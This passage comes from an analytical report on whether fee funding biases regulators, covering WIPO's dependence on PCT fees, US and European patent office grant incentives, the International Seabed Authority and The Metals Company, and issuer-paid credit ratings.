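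The United States got a new name and closer reporting for the fund, but the approved budget kept the fund's work, the registry's Lisbon estimate and the development goals. The United States could have blocked the budget but chose not to, so the outcome does not show how much it could have won by holding out. However, it could not use withheld dues to apply pressure, as it has at the UN.

### Do fees favour heavy filers?

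Applicants from China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany filed 78 per cent of PCT applications in 2024. If every application brings in the same amount, American applicants will pay WIPO about 135 million francs in 2026 and 2027, while their government pays 2.3 million. Chinese applicants will pay about 190 million and their government 0.9 million.

Critics from developing countries have long argued that an agency paid by patent applicants will promote patents whether or not poorer countries gain from them. Argentina and Brazil proposed a Development Agenda in 2004, and in 2007 WIPO's members adopted 45 recommendations. Under these, WIPO should consider countries' levels of development and public access to knowledge alongside the protection of rights. The dispute was still active in July 2026, when African countries, India and Brazil asked the Secretariat to show measurable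 results under the agenda instead of describing activities, as Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026) reports.

WIPO's staff have reason to want more filings. The organisation can spend another 341,870 francs for every 1,000 applications above the forecast, under a formula that the PCT assembly approved in 2007. Tang's administration has set up a Future Growth Taskforce for customer service and marketing. The budget lists falling filings as a financial risk, with more marketing as the response, and declining confidence in intellectual property as a risk to WIPO's influence. Officials whose departments would shrink if countries lost interest in patents have a conflict of interest when they advise poor countries that may need fewer of them.

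Still, the fees may not be the main cause. WIPO's founding convention requires it to promote the protection of intellectual property throughout the world, and it would have that task even if governments paid for everything. No similar agency is financed by dues, so a comparison can't help separate the effect of the fees from that of the mandate.

The fees also pay for the work that the critics want. The budget classes 207 million francs as development expenditure, nearly six times the member states' combined contributions. That is 23.4 per cent of spending, up from 21.4 per cent in the previous budget. Tang has cited this share in defence of the budget, adding that WIPO does not give "handouts" but helps countries build conditions in which their own inventors and artists can earn a living.

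WIPO counts spending as development expenditure if it serves developing countries or former planned economies and rich countries do not get the equivalent. About 20.6 million of the 207 million falls under wider use of WIPO's own filing systems, services and data, and another 44 million under knowledge and skills in intellectual property. Spending on teaching a country to file patents will not reassure a critic who doubts that it needs more of them. The development share therefore shows that poorer countries receive a good deal of the patent money, but not whether the advice that comes with it is balanced.

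The governments of countries with many applicants also defend those applicants' interests. In 2024 WIPO's members concluded a treaty requiring patent applicants to disclose where they got the genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, on which their inventions are based. A year later, Flynn and Deady report, the United States opposed adding such a requirement to the PCT, arguing that the system had to remain an effective tool for applicants. The United States was defending its companies, and might have done so however WIPO was financed. Members had also concluded the treaty by consensus, even though it burdens the applicants whose fees fund WIPO.

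Some of the advantage of rich countries predates the fee income, and developing countries would object to it even if filing were free. The Coordination Committee nominates the Director General, and most of its members come from the executive committees of two treaties whose early members were mostly rich countries. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, points out that the committee's make-up has not kept up with the growth in membership. Five of the committee's seats have been empty since 2011. Asian and Pacific countries proposed using them to correct the imbalance, but in 2025 the Assemblies kept the existing arrangement until at least 2027. The budget committee has long had 53 members, though its mandate does not require that number.

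WIPO's managers have a more practical concern about relying on a single system. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reports that Francis Gurry, then Director General, warned members in 2018 that outside events could make dependence on the PCT risky. The PCT then supplied 75 per cent of revenue, and Gurry hoped for growth from Madrid and Hague. Eight years later, the PCT's share is 76 per cent. A 10 per cent drop in PCT fees over two years would cost about 72 million francs, twice the members' total dues. Reserves at the target level would cover such a loss three times over, and the Secretariat also budgets on its economist's low forecast. A longer decline would force the Secretariat to cut its work or ask governments for more money, and governments would then regain some of the financial power they have lost.

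### What protects WIPO from its customers

WIPO's fees come from many payers, none of them large. The biggest user of the PCT in 2024, the Chinese company Huawei, had about 6,600 published applications, roughly 2.4 per cent of the year's total, worth some 9 million francs in fees. If Huawei threatened to leave unless WIPO did it a favour, WIPO would stand to lose about 2 per cent of a year's income, and Huawei would have to file separately in each country instead. An ordinary applicant with one or two inventions would have almost no leverage.

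Applicants sometimes file less at the same time, for instance in a recession. PCT filings fell by 1.9 per cent in 2023. But companies that file less because they have cut their research budgets are not punishing WIPO for a decision, and WIPO's staff could not win them back by being lenient.

Applicants also have little to ask of WIPO, which checks only their paperwork. A refusal usually means something is missing, and the applicant can often correct it. Because the fee is due on filing, WIPO gains nothing from the later grant of a patent. Trademarks are a partial exception, since renewals supplied 31 per cent of WIPO's Madrid income in 2024 and owners are less likely to renew marks that national offices have refused. But WIPO could not protect this income by being lenient, because the national offices make those refusals.

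WIPO's large number of payers and its lack of discretion are separate protections, and its record cannot show how well the first would work without the second. If WIPO began to grant patents, no single applicant could put much pressure on it, but all applicants would want an easier examination, and its income would depend on keeping them as a group. The national and regional offices that receive WIPO's files already grant patents, and many of them also depend on fees.

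## Do patent offices that live on fees grant too many patents?

WIPO forwards patent applications to national and regional offices, which decide whether each invention is new and not obvious from what people already knew. A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using the invention for up to 20 years, so a wrongly granted patent raises prices and can keep competitors out of a field.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) charges applicants less than it spends examining their applications. It makes up the difference with fees it receives only if it grants the patent. In *Promoting the Useful Arts*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Wasserman (2019) said she knew of no other federal agency whose main decision affected its budget in this way. She noted that the Food and Drug Administration gets no extra fee for approving a drug.

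### What one application earns

Under the USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a large company pays $2,000 for filing, search and examination. If the office grants the patent, the company pays an issue fee of $1,290. To keep the patent in force, it must pay renewal fees of $2,150 three and a half years after the grant, $4,040 after seven and a half years and $8,280 after eleven and a half. Small companies, non-profit bodies and independent inventors get 60 per cent off. "Micro" applicants, mostly people with modest incomes and few earlier applications, get 80 per cent off.

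The average examination cost about $4,300 in 2017, and the office appears to have stopped reporting the figure since. It expected to spend $2.835 billion on patent examination in 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO’s Final Rule on FY 2025 Patent Fees Drops Divisive Proposals* (2024). If that paid for 600,000 examinations, including repeat applications, each cost about $4,700. The table uses this rough figure to show how much the office has gained or lost on one application at each stage.

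| Last stage reached | Large company | Small applicant | Micro applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −$2,700 | −$3,900 | −$4,300 |
| Grant and issue fee | −$1,410 | −$3,384 | −$4,042 |
| First renewal | +$740 | −$2,524 | −$3,612 |
| Second renewal | +$4,780 | −$908 | −$2,804 |
| Third renewal | +$13,060 | +$2,404 | −$1,148 |

By the time an examiner decides, the office has already spent the $4,700. At the average renewal rates for 1983 to 2010, granting a patent to a large company would bring in about $9,300 in later fees, while refusing it would bring in none. A company that wants protection in the United States cannot apply to a rival office instead, so the USPTO does not risk losing a client by refusing. The temptation to grant comes almost entirely from the fees that the office collects only if it grants the patent.

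### The 1991 experiment

Until 1991, fees covered roughly half of the US patent office's costs and taxpayers paid most of the rest. Congress then raised fees by about 70 per cent and made the office fund itself almost entirely from them. It kept control of the main fees, so the office could not raise them to cover a shortfall. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2013) treated the reform as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some cases more than others.

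Frakes and Wasserman compared how grant rates changed in different technologies after the 1991 reform. Comparing overall rates before and after it would prove little, because the quality of applications may also have changed. Owners renewed about 94 per cent of semiconductor patents at the first deadline, but only about 62 per cent of patents on amusement devices. The renewal fee is the same in both fields, so the office earns more on average from granting a semiconductor patent. If fees influenced decisions, grant rates for semiconductors should have risen relative to those for amusement devices after the reform. A change that affected both fields equally would not alter this comparison.

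They used freedom of information requests to get records from 1983 to 2010 and sorted the applications into 37 technologies. After 1991, a technology's grant rate rose by 5.9 percentage points more than another's for every ten points by which its renewal rate was higher. The rise was 6.8 points greater in the quarter of technologies with the highest renewal rates than in the quarter with the lowest. Both effects are large relative to the average grant rate of about 70 per cent. The grant rate for large companies, which then paid twice as much as small applicants, also rose by 6.4 points relative to the rate for small applicants.

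The bias was stronger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman built a yearly index that divides income from issue and renewal fees by the cost of examining the applications in the queue. When the index fell by about a quarter, the gap between two technologies ten points apart in renewal rate widened by another 2.9 points. This also fits with the gap taking several years to appear, since new income from the third renewal fee left the office comparatively well off in the early 1990s.

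The gap was smaller in years when Congress withheld part of the office's fee income, which gave the office less reason to earn extra fees. In 2002, for example, Congress withheld $304 million.

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that officials were trying to keep an underfunded office going rather than enlarge its budget for their own benefit. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the bias. Financial strain overlapped in time with Congress's withholding of fees, and when Frakes and Wasserman included both in one calculation, they could no longer distinguish the effect of strain across technologies from zero. The effect remained in the comparison between large and small applicants.

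They also tested other explanations. The grant rates had not already been diverging in this way before 1991. The result held when they excluded software and business methods, where the law had changed, and when they accounted for the new patent term introduced in 1995. Large companies had not become more selective about what they filed either, since the number of their applications had, if anything, grown faster than that of small applicants.

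This design can't show how many bad patents the office issued, because it would miss a bias that raised all grant rates equally and doesn't test whether the additional patents were invalid. It also doesn't show how a budget problem affected examiners' decisions. Managers may have encouraged grants in profitable fields, or examiners may have acted without instructions because they knew a shortfall could reduce their overtime. One former examiner recalled being encouraged to allow patents when the office reported low fee income.

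### Repeat applications and hurried examiners

The USPTO can never reject a patent application for good, because the applicant can file again. Each repeat application costs the office more to examine than it earns in fees, so the office can save money by granting the patent early.

*Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2015) used records of 4.7 million applications to test whether a backlog leads the office to grant patents so that applicants won't file again. It compared technologies with many repeat applications, such as software and surgical instruments, with those that have few. From the mid-1990s, when the backlog began to grow quickly, grant rates rose in the first group relative to the second. By the time of the study, more than 600,000 applications were waiting, nearly 40 per cent of them repeats. Taxpayer funding would not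 remove this incentive to grant patents if it left the office equally short of staff.

Lack of time also leads to more grants. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and if they cannot find and explain a reason for refusal, they must grant the patent. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) reports that examiners' grant rates rise by 13 to 29 per cent when they are promoted from a junior grade to a senior one and their time per application falls by half. If all examiners had as much time as junior examiners, the office would issue roughly 40,000 fewer patents a year.

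The patents that examiners granted with less time also did worse when the same applicants applied in Europe and Japan, which suggests that many of them were mistakes. Since American examiners refuse more applications when they have more time, much of the problem looks like underfunding rather than capture. But the fee schedule also favors granting, because the office gets paid when it grants a patent by mistake and loses money when it correctly refuses one.

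### Can the office raise its fees instead?

The America Invents Act of 2011 allowed the USPTO to set its own fees, provided that in total they only cover its costs. The economists de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024) offer the best defence of the office in *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options*, a study they prepared independently with USPTO funding. They argue that the office can now respond to a shortfall by changing its fees, which is quicker and more reliable than granting patents whose renewal fees arrive years later. They also doubt that a budget problem would affect examiners, who by law must grant a patent unless the application fails a specific requirement.

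They also defend late fees on the grounds that applicants rarely know at the start what an invention is worth. With late fees, applicants can pay once the invention earns money, or let the patent lapse if it does not. Others are then free to use the inventions whose patents have lapsed, and the fees on successful patents help pay for examining the failures.

The power to raise fees probably helps with a long shortage but is less useful in a sudden one. The latest fee changes took effect more than nine months after the proposal was published in April 2024, whereas the office collects an issue fee soon after it decides to grant a patent. In 2016, when the office already had the power to raise fees, it collected about $200 million less than Congress had authorised it to spend, and its reserve covered only $148 million of the gap.

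The argument about examiners is weaker, because they had the same legal duty in the years Frakes and Wasserman studied, and grant rates diverged anyway. The bias may well have shrunk since 2011, and De Rassenfosse and Jaffe give reasons to expect this, but they did not measure grant rates under the new system. Their data concern whether fees deter new applicants.

The USPTO's power to set its own fees is also temporary. Kass (2025), in *Economists Say USPTO Should Keep Fee-Setting Authority*, reported that it would expire in 2026. In September 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents many of the companies that pay the fees, supported renewal in a statement for a House hearing. The Chamber wanted rigorous examination and timely decisions. Without the power, the office would again depend on fees that are collected late in the patent process and that it could not change, as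 it did between 1991 and 2011.

### Charging the full cost first

Frakes and Wasserman propose raising examination fees to cover the cost of examination and abolishing the issue fee. Owners would still pay renewal fees, since these encourage them to give up patents they do not use, but that money would go into a separate fund that the office could not spend on its own operations. The office would then receive the same income whether it granted or refused a patent.

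The drawback is the cost to small applicants. A small company now pays $800 to apply and a micro applicant $400, but at full cost both would be charged about $4,700 before any subsidy. The law currently guarantees their discount. The renewal fund would subsidise them instead, but the subsidy could shrink if many more of them applied. Frakes and Wasserman accept that this moves some financial risk from the office to the applicants. They suggest that Congress could pay the subsidy from general taxation, or that the office could at least charge large companies the full cost.

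It is hard to predict how many small applicants would give up. Lawyers and other expenses typically cost more than $10,000, so the office's fee is a small part of the total. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe found that modest changes in application fees had no measurable effect on whether newcomers applied, but they warn against extending this result to large changes, and the fee for a small company without a subsidy would rise almost sixfold.

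The USPTO could do part of this without Congress. IPWatchdog reports that the office interprets the law as letting it set individual fees at any level, as long as total patent revenue matches total patent costs. But Frakes and Wasserman warned in 2013 that a partial change could backfire. If the office raised examination fees and lowered later fees without eliminating them, it would run short less often, but each extra grant would bring in less money. When it did run short, it would have to grant more patents to close the gap.

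### The European Patent Office

The European Patent Office (EPO), an international organisation with 39 member states that is separate from the European Union, is also funded by fees. It collects more per application than the USPTO before deciding whether to grant a patent. In 2017, according to Frakes and Wasserman, it charged about $5,000 to examine an application for which the USPTO charged $1,600. It also charges yearly renewal fees on applications pending after two years, and keeps all of that money.

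After a grant, the owner pays renewal fees to the national office of each country where the patent is to stay in force, and those offices pass half to the EPO. Since June 2023, owners have also been able to choose a unitary patent, which covers many EU countries for a single yearly fee. The EPO collects this fee and passes half to those countries. The EPO therefore earns money from granting patents, as the USPTO does, but it can also earn money by deciding slowly.

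Some staff at the European Patent Office (EPO) say quality has suffered. In 2018 more than 900 examiners signed a petition complaining that pressure to produce kept them from doing their work properly. Four German patent law firms made a similar complaint in an open letter that year. More recently, Siemens and other large companies formed the Industry Patent Quality Charter to press for more thorough searches and examinations. The EPO's management denies a general decline, citing its own quality checks and surveys in which most users say they are satisfied.

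Examiners and managers both have an interest in the answer, since examiners want lighter workloads and managers want to show that faster decisions have done no harm. Surveys of applicants and their lawyers are a poor guide to wrongly granted patents, because these mostly harm competitors. The companies' complaint carries more weight because they pay the fees and are asking for stricter treatment. Heavy filers such as Siemens can want strict examination because they have to defend themselves against other firms' weak patents, and their own patents are worth more if they survive in court. However, researchers cannot use these complaints to separate the effect of fees from that of production targets, as they could with the 1991 reform in the United States.

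Competitors have one protection, because anyone can oppose a European patent at the EPO within nine months of its grant. Government oversight is less reassuring. The member states choose the EPO's president and approve its budget through its Administrative Council, where many delegates run national patent offices. Those offices collect renewal fees on the patents the EPO grants, so they would lose income if the council pressed for more refusals.

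## Do mining contractors' fees bias the International Seabed Authority?

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national jurisdiction, which covers about half of the Earth's surface. Critics accuse it of serving the companies that want to mine there. Those companies' fees can explain only a small part of how the Authority behaves today, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially and member states still pay for most of its work. The fees are still a plausible source of bias, since the Authority has few payers and, like the US patent office, would earn more by granting a right than by refusing it.

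### Regulator and promoter

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority and made the minerals of the international seabed "the common heritage of humankind". The Authority must organise mining for everyone's benefit and also protect the marine environment from it. So far it has issued only exploration contracts, which give a company or state agency the exclusive right to survey a stretch of seabed. Contractors are mainly interested in nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A private contractor needs a member state to sponsor it.

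All members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy and approves the budget. The 36-state Council awards contracts and negotiates the rules for mining. It elects the 41 experts of the Legal and Technical Commission, who examine applications, supervise contractors and advise the Council. The Secretary-General leads the Secretariat, which is the permanent staff.

The Council can hardly overrule the Commission when it recommends a contract, even though the Commission's role is formally advisory. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, explains that a refusal requires two thirds of the Council and a majority in each of its voting groups. One group consists of the four states that have invested most in seabed mining. Two of them could therefore prevent the other 34 Council members from refusing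 a contract.

### Who pays now

The International Seabed Authority (2026) first proposed spending $37.9 million in 2027 and 2028. Members found this too much and approved $30.7 million, the figure in a revised proposal issued in July (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The last column below assumes that contractors and the European Union still pay what the first proposal forecast.

| Source of income | Proposed budget | Approved budget (estimate) |
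|---|---|---|
| Member states' assessed contributions | $31.4 million (83%) | $24.2 million (79%) |
| Contractors' annual overhead charges | $6.2 million (16%) | $6.2 million (20%) |
| European Union | $0.3 million (1%) | $0.3 million (1%) |
| Total | $37.9 million | $30.7 million |

On these figures the Authority is not a fee-funded body. The overhead charge is meant to cover the cost of administering and supervising each contract. With about 30 contracts in force, it comes to roughly $100,000 a year for each. Applicants also pay a fee, normally $500,000 for an exploration contract, whether or not the Authority approves the application. The treaty requires the Authority to refund whatever it does not spend on processing the application. Approval adds the annual charge, but most of that should go toward supervising the new contract.

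Unpaid dues don't force the Authority to seek money from contractors either. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) expressed concern that 49 members were at least two years behind on their dues. But members' total debt from earlier years was only $572,698, about 5 per cent of one year's contributions.

Voluntary donations are a smaller but more awkward source of money. In its budget decision, the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2026) encouraged contractors, among others, to give to the Authority's voluntary trust funds. One of these funds pays for Commission members from developing countries to attend meetings, and in June it was overdrawn by $115,418. A contractor that gave to this fund would be helping to pay the travel costs of people who supervise it.

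### Who would pay later

Under the treaty, members pay the Authority's running costs until it has enough money from other sources. Once mining begins, royalties would cover those costs first, and countries would share any royalties left over.

The Council has not agreed on a royalty rate, so these numbers are invented. If a single mine sold $500 million worth of metal a year and paid a 3 per cent royalty, the Authority would receive $15 million, nearly its whole yearly budget. It would then depend on one company more heavily than the UN depends on the United States, and would also have to decide whether to suspend that company's mine when something went wrong.

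U4 argues that member states have a financial reason to approve mining, because they could then stop paying dues. The saving would be trivial for most of them. Cambodia, which joined in February 2026, owes $953 for the rest of that year. Even the largest contributor, whose share is capped at 22 per cent, would pay about $2.7 million a year under the approved budget. A state that sponsors or owns a mining company has far more at stake in the mine than in its dues.

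The Secretariat's interest in mining is easier to see. The Secretary-General asked for 43 per cent more money than in the previous two years, arguing that the Authority had to be ready before any mining revenue arrived. The request is hard to interpret because a careful regulator would also want inspectors and data systems in place before the first mine opened. The Authority's members, not the contractors, still decide how fast it grows, and they cut the increase to 16 per cent.

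### How good is the evidence of capture?

Michael Lodge, the Authority's Secretary-General from 2017 to 2024, appeared in a 2018 promotional video for DeepGreen, which later became The Metals Company. His well-documented appearance made the Authority look close to a company it oversees. It is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because nothing in it ties Lodge to a particular decision in the company's favour. The company's fees were also too small a share of the Authority's income to explain his appearance.

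Newspapers have published more serious allegations against the Authority, including misuse of funds and bribery. The Secretariat denied misconduct, and the allegations remain unproven. U4 did not try to check whether they were true, but it found no sign of an independent investigation and no mechanism for holding one.

There is much stronger evidence that contractors take part in regulating themselves. In 2019 DeepGreen's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the Council from the seat of Nauru, the Pacific state that sponsored one of the company's subsidiaries. U4 reports that in 2022 the president of the Council was also the head of a contractor. It adds that contractors have employed members of the Commission, apparently without consequences, although the treaty forbids Commission members from having any financial interest in seabed mining. In 2025 nine countries held or sponsored contracts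 while sitting on the Assembly, the Council, the Commission and the Finance Committee.

These are plain conflicts of interest, though they do not prove that any decision would have been different without them. Few people know enough about the deep seabed to judge an application, and many of them have worked for a contractor. The treaty also makes some overlap between regulators and contractors unavoidable. Wholly state-owned bodies hold most of the contracts, so the states on the Council often supervise their own contractors and one another's.

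The secrecy is also well documented. The Commission meets in private and publishes only short reports. The Authority does not publish its contracts, and in many cases even the Council does not see how contractors have performed. Contractors mostly report on themselves, and plans for a staff of inspectors are still under discussion. U4 accepts that closed meetings may protect Commission members from political pressure. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the Commission's conclusions with the data behind them, which would be the best way to find a bias or for the Authority to show there is none.

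The treaty links the Authority's budget to mining, but the Authority has never ruled on an application to mine, so nobody can yet check whether the prospect of royalties influences its decisions. Its slowness is evidence against bias, because an organisation in a hurry to collect royalties would probably have finished the mining code, the rules for commercial extraction, by now. The Authority has been working on the code since 2014, and in July 2026 the Council postponed further negotiation until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blamed the missing rules.

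### What would remain without the fees

If member states paid for everything and contractors paid nothing, almost everything that critics object to today would remain. The treaty would still be based on the assumption that mining will happen, and most of the Authority's reason to exist would still depend on mining. Two investor states could still protect a contract from refusal. Sponsors would still sit on the Council, and the Commission would still meet in private.

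Before the first mine opens, the Authority's members could ensure that the Secretariat cannot expect to grow on mining revenue and that no mining company can become its main source of income. They could, for instance, keep paying the running costs themselves and put all royalties into the Common Heritage Fund. The Finance Committee is now studying this fund, which would share the proceeds among countries. Countries that expected large payments from it would still have a reason to favour mining, but the Authority's staff would not depend on mining for their salaries.

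U4's recommendations fit this reading. U4 calls for a public register of interests, published contracts, an ombudsperson and a gap of at least 12 months before staff can move between the Authority and a contractor. None of its proposals would change where the Authority's money comes from.

### A new Secretary-General and an old problem

Member states replaced Lodge in 2024 with Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, who took office in January 2025 and has publicly committed to reform. The Council is now discussing a policy to protect whistle-blowers. In July 2026 it welcomed the Commission's decision to name contractors whose performance needs attention, and asked the Secretary-General to keep naming them each year.

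Relations between the Secretariat and the members who check its spending are still poor. In July 2026 the Finance Committee expressed "grave concern" at some of the answers it received. It questioned whether $150,000 a year would be enough for 19 legal cases brought by staff dismissed in January 2025, and objected that the cost was hidden among general staff expenses. The Assembly then called for a clearer account of litigation costs and asked the Secretary-General to explore using the UN system's auditors. These complaints concern management and do not involve contractors, but they suggest that the lack of openness did not depend on one Secretary-General's relations with one company.

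Contractors have sought to attend the Authority's meetings as observers. An industry group, the Seafloor Mineral Developers Association, applied in 2024 and again in 2025 for the observer status that the Authority gives to non-governmental organisations. According to U4, the group said it would represent the interests of nodule contractors. The association has since dissolved, but in 2025 the Assembly agreed that contractors could attend as observers in their own right. By May 2026 four had applied, according to draft guidelines from the International Seabed Authority (2026). Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, were subsidiaries of The Metals Company.

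The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported from the Assembly that Nauru, Tonga, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago supported the guidelines, while Britain, Australia and Singapore wanted more discussion. Campaign groups warned of growing corporate capture and said that commercial stakeholders were not neutral observers. On 31 July the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2026) adopted an interim arrangement for that year's requests.

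The campaigners are right that a company with a contract at stake differs from a conservation charity. Still, observer status may improve on what happened in 2019, because delegates can see whom an observer represents. Observer status would help most if the Authority also barred contractors' staff from speaking for states and the Commission's members had to declare their employers.

### The Metals Company goes to Washington

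The United States never joined the Law of the Sea treaty, but a 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian company, applied through an American subsidiary. Mongabay reports that it asked for many of the areas its other subsidiaries were already exploring under contracts with the Authority.

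Carvalho had warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In July 2025 the Council asked for more information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts, and in March 2026 the Commission singled out two, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, for possible non-compliance. When NORI asked about the legal basis for the questions, the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session.

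In June both companies took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. It was the first dispute of its kind before the tribunal's seabed chamber (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case. On 18 July the judges unanimously let the inquiry continue, but told the Authority to respect due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026).

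Both sides welcomed or accepted the order. The company presented it as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, while the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026) stressed that the judges had not ruled on the merits and that the inquiry would continue. The order does not settle whether NORI has broken its contract, but it shows that the Authority can be taken to court when it treats a contractor carelessly. A member of the public who thinks the Authority has been too lenient has no comparable remedy, and U4 notes that the Authority has no procedure for public complaints.

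Days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. Greenpeace called this a dangerous precedent and pointed out that data NORI had gathered under its contract with the Authority then went into the company's American applications. France, Germany and several other states said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

Fees are a poor explanation for the extension. It will bring the Authority roughly $100,000 a year, or about half a million dollars over five years, and the Authority will have to spend money on supervision. At the same meeting, the Council extended a German and a Chinese contract, both on the Commission's recommendation. The Authority had also promised the judges to treat NORI's application fairly and keep it separate from the inquiry. Refusing the extension during the lawsuit would have looked like retaliation.

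### What the threat to leave is worth

The Metals Company's real leverage comes from having a second regulator. If the Authority is slow or strict, the company can mine under an American permit and pay the Authority no royalties. If the permit fails, its subsidiaries still have their contracts and can apply to the Authority for a mine. The Council kept the option of applying to the Authority open for another five years by extending NORI's contract.

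The Authority has more to lose than the two subsidiaries' charges, which come to about 1.3 per cent of its annual budget. A mine outside its rules would weaken its claim that it alone can authorise mining on the international seabed. Other companies might follow, and several more applications were pending in Washington in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Applications outside the treaty also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise, its planned mining arm, which is meant to give poorer countries a share in the industry. So the Authority would have reason to keep the company inside the system even if contractors paid it nothing.

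Leaving has risks for the company too. Treaty members have agreed not to recognise rights to seabed minerals obtained outside the Authority's system, which could make it difficult to process or sell the metal in most of the world. The American permit is not certain either. NOAA has certified the company's exploration application, a step towards a licence, but conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public. According to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the company said in November that it expected a decision on both the licence and the mining permit by mid-December.

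So far there is little sign that the threat has made the Authority more lenient. The Authority opened its inquiry because The Metals Company had turned to the US government, and the Council did not rush the mining code to win the company back. The contract extension may reflect a fear of losing the company, but legal caution explains it just as well. The Authority's slowness may help the company more than any favour. The Council has given the Commission until the end of its mid-2027 meetings to supply the information that the two subsidiaries asked for. The company will probably know whether it can mine under American law well before the Authority decides whether the subsidiaries have broken their contracts.

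## What did paying for ratings do to credit ratings?

For about sixty years, credit rating agencies sold ratings to investors, but since around 1970 they have mostly charged the issuers of the bonds. Researchers can therefore compare ratings before and after the change. Ratings of company bonds rose slightly after it. Charging issuers did far more damage to ratings of mortgage securities, where a few large issuers could choose among agencies.

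### From manuals to issuers' fees

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railway bonds that he sold to investors, and competitors copied him. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, recounts that from 1936 regulators allowed American banks to buy only bonds that recognised manuals classed as "investment grade". On today's scale, which runs from AAA down to D, that means BBB− or better. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, named Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings counted.

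White says that nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies began charging issuers, but he offers two likely reasons. Photocopiers were spreading in the late 1960s, which let investors free ride by copying a manual instead of buying it. Issuers also had reason to pay, because banks and insurers could not buy their bonds until they were rated. As early as 1968, a reporter asked an S&P vice president whether fees from cities that issued bonds might create a conflict of interest, and the vice president said no.

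By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 on a bond of $500 million.

### Four years with different payers

Moody's began charging companies for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this overlap to study company bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

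Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why the gap closed.

The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the fees caused the rise, since a general change of method would have raised other ratings too. The comparison doesn't show whether S&P's ratings before 1974 were accurate or too strict.

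### Two kinds of competitor

Fitch was a small agency until it grew through mergers in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings in the industries where Fitch gained most.

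Those ratings rose. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, roughly one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, or one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances. Ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

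Becker and Milbourn think Fitch's growth left Moody's and S&P with less future profit to protect. They doubt that certification shopping explains the result, because both agencies rate nearly all public company bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. A company therefore cannot suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay.

Later research disputes part of this, and suggests that competition for issuers' fees can inflate ratings but does not do so everywhere. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from Japan is closer to the original finding. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study in which S&P's ratings of Japanese firms rose, relative to other countries,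 after the United States recognised a Japanese competitor and S&P's market power in Japan weakened. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did.

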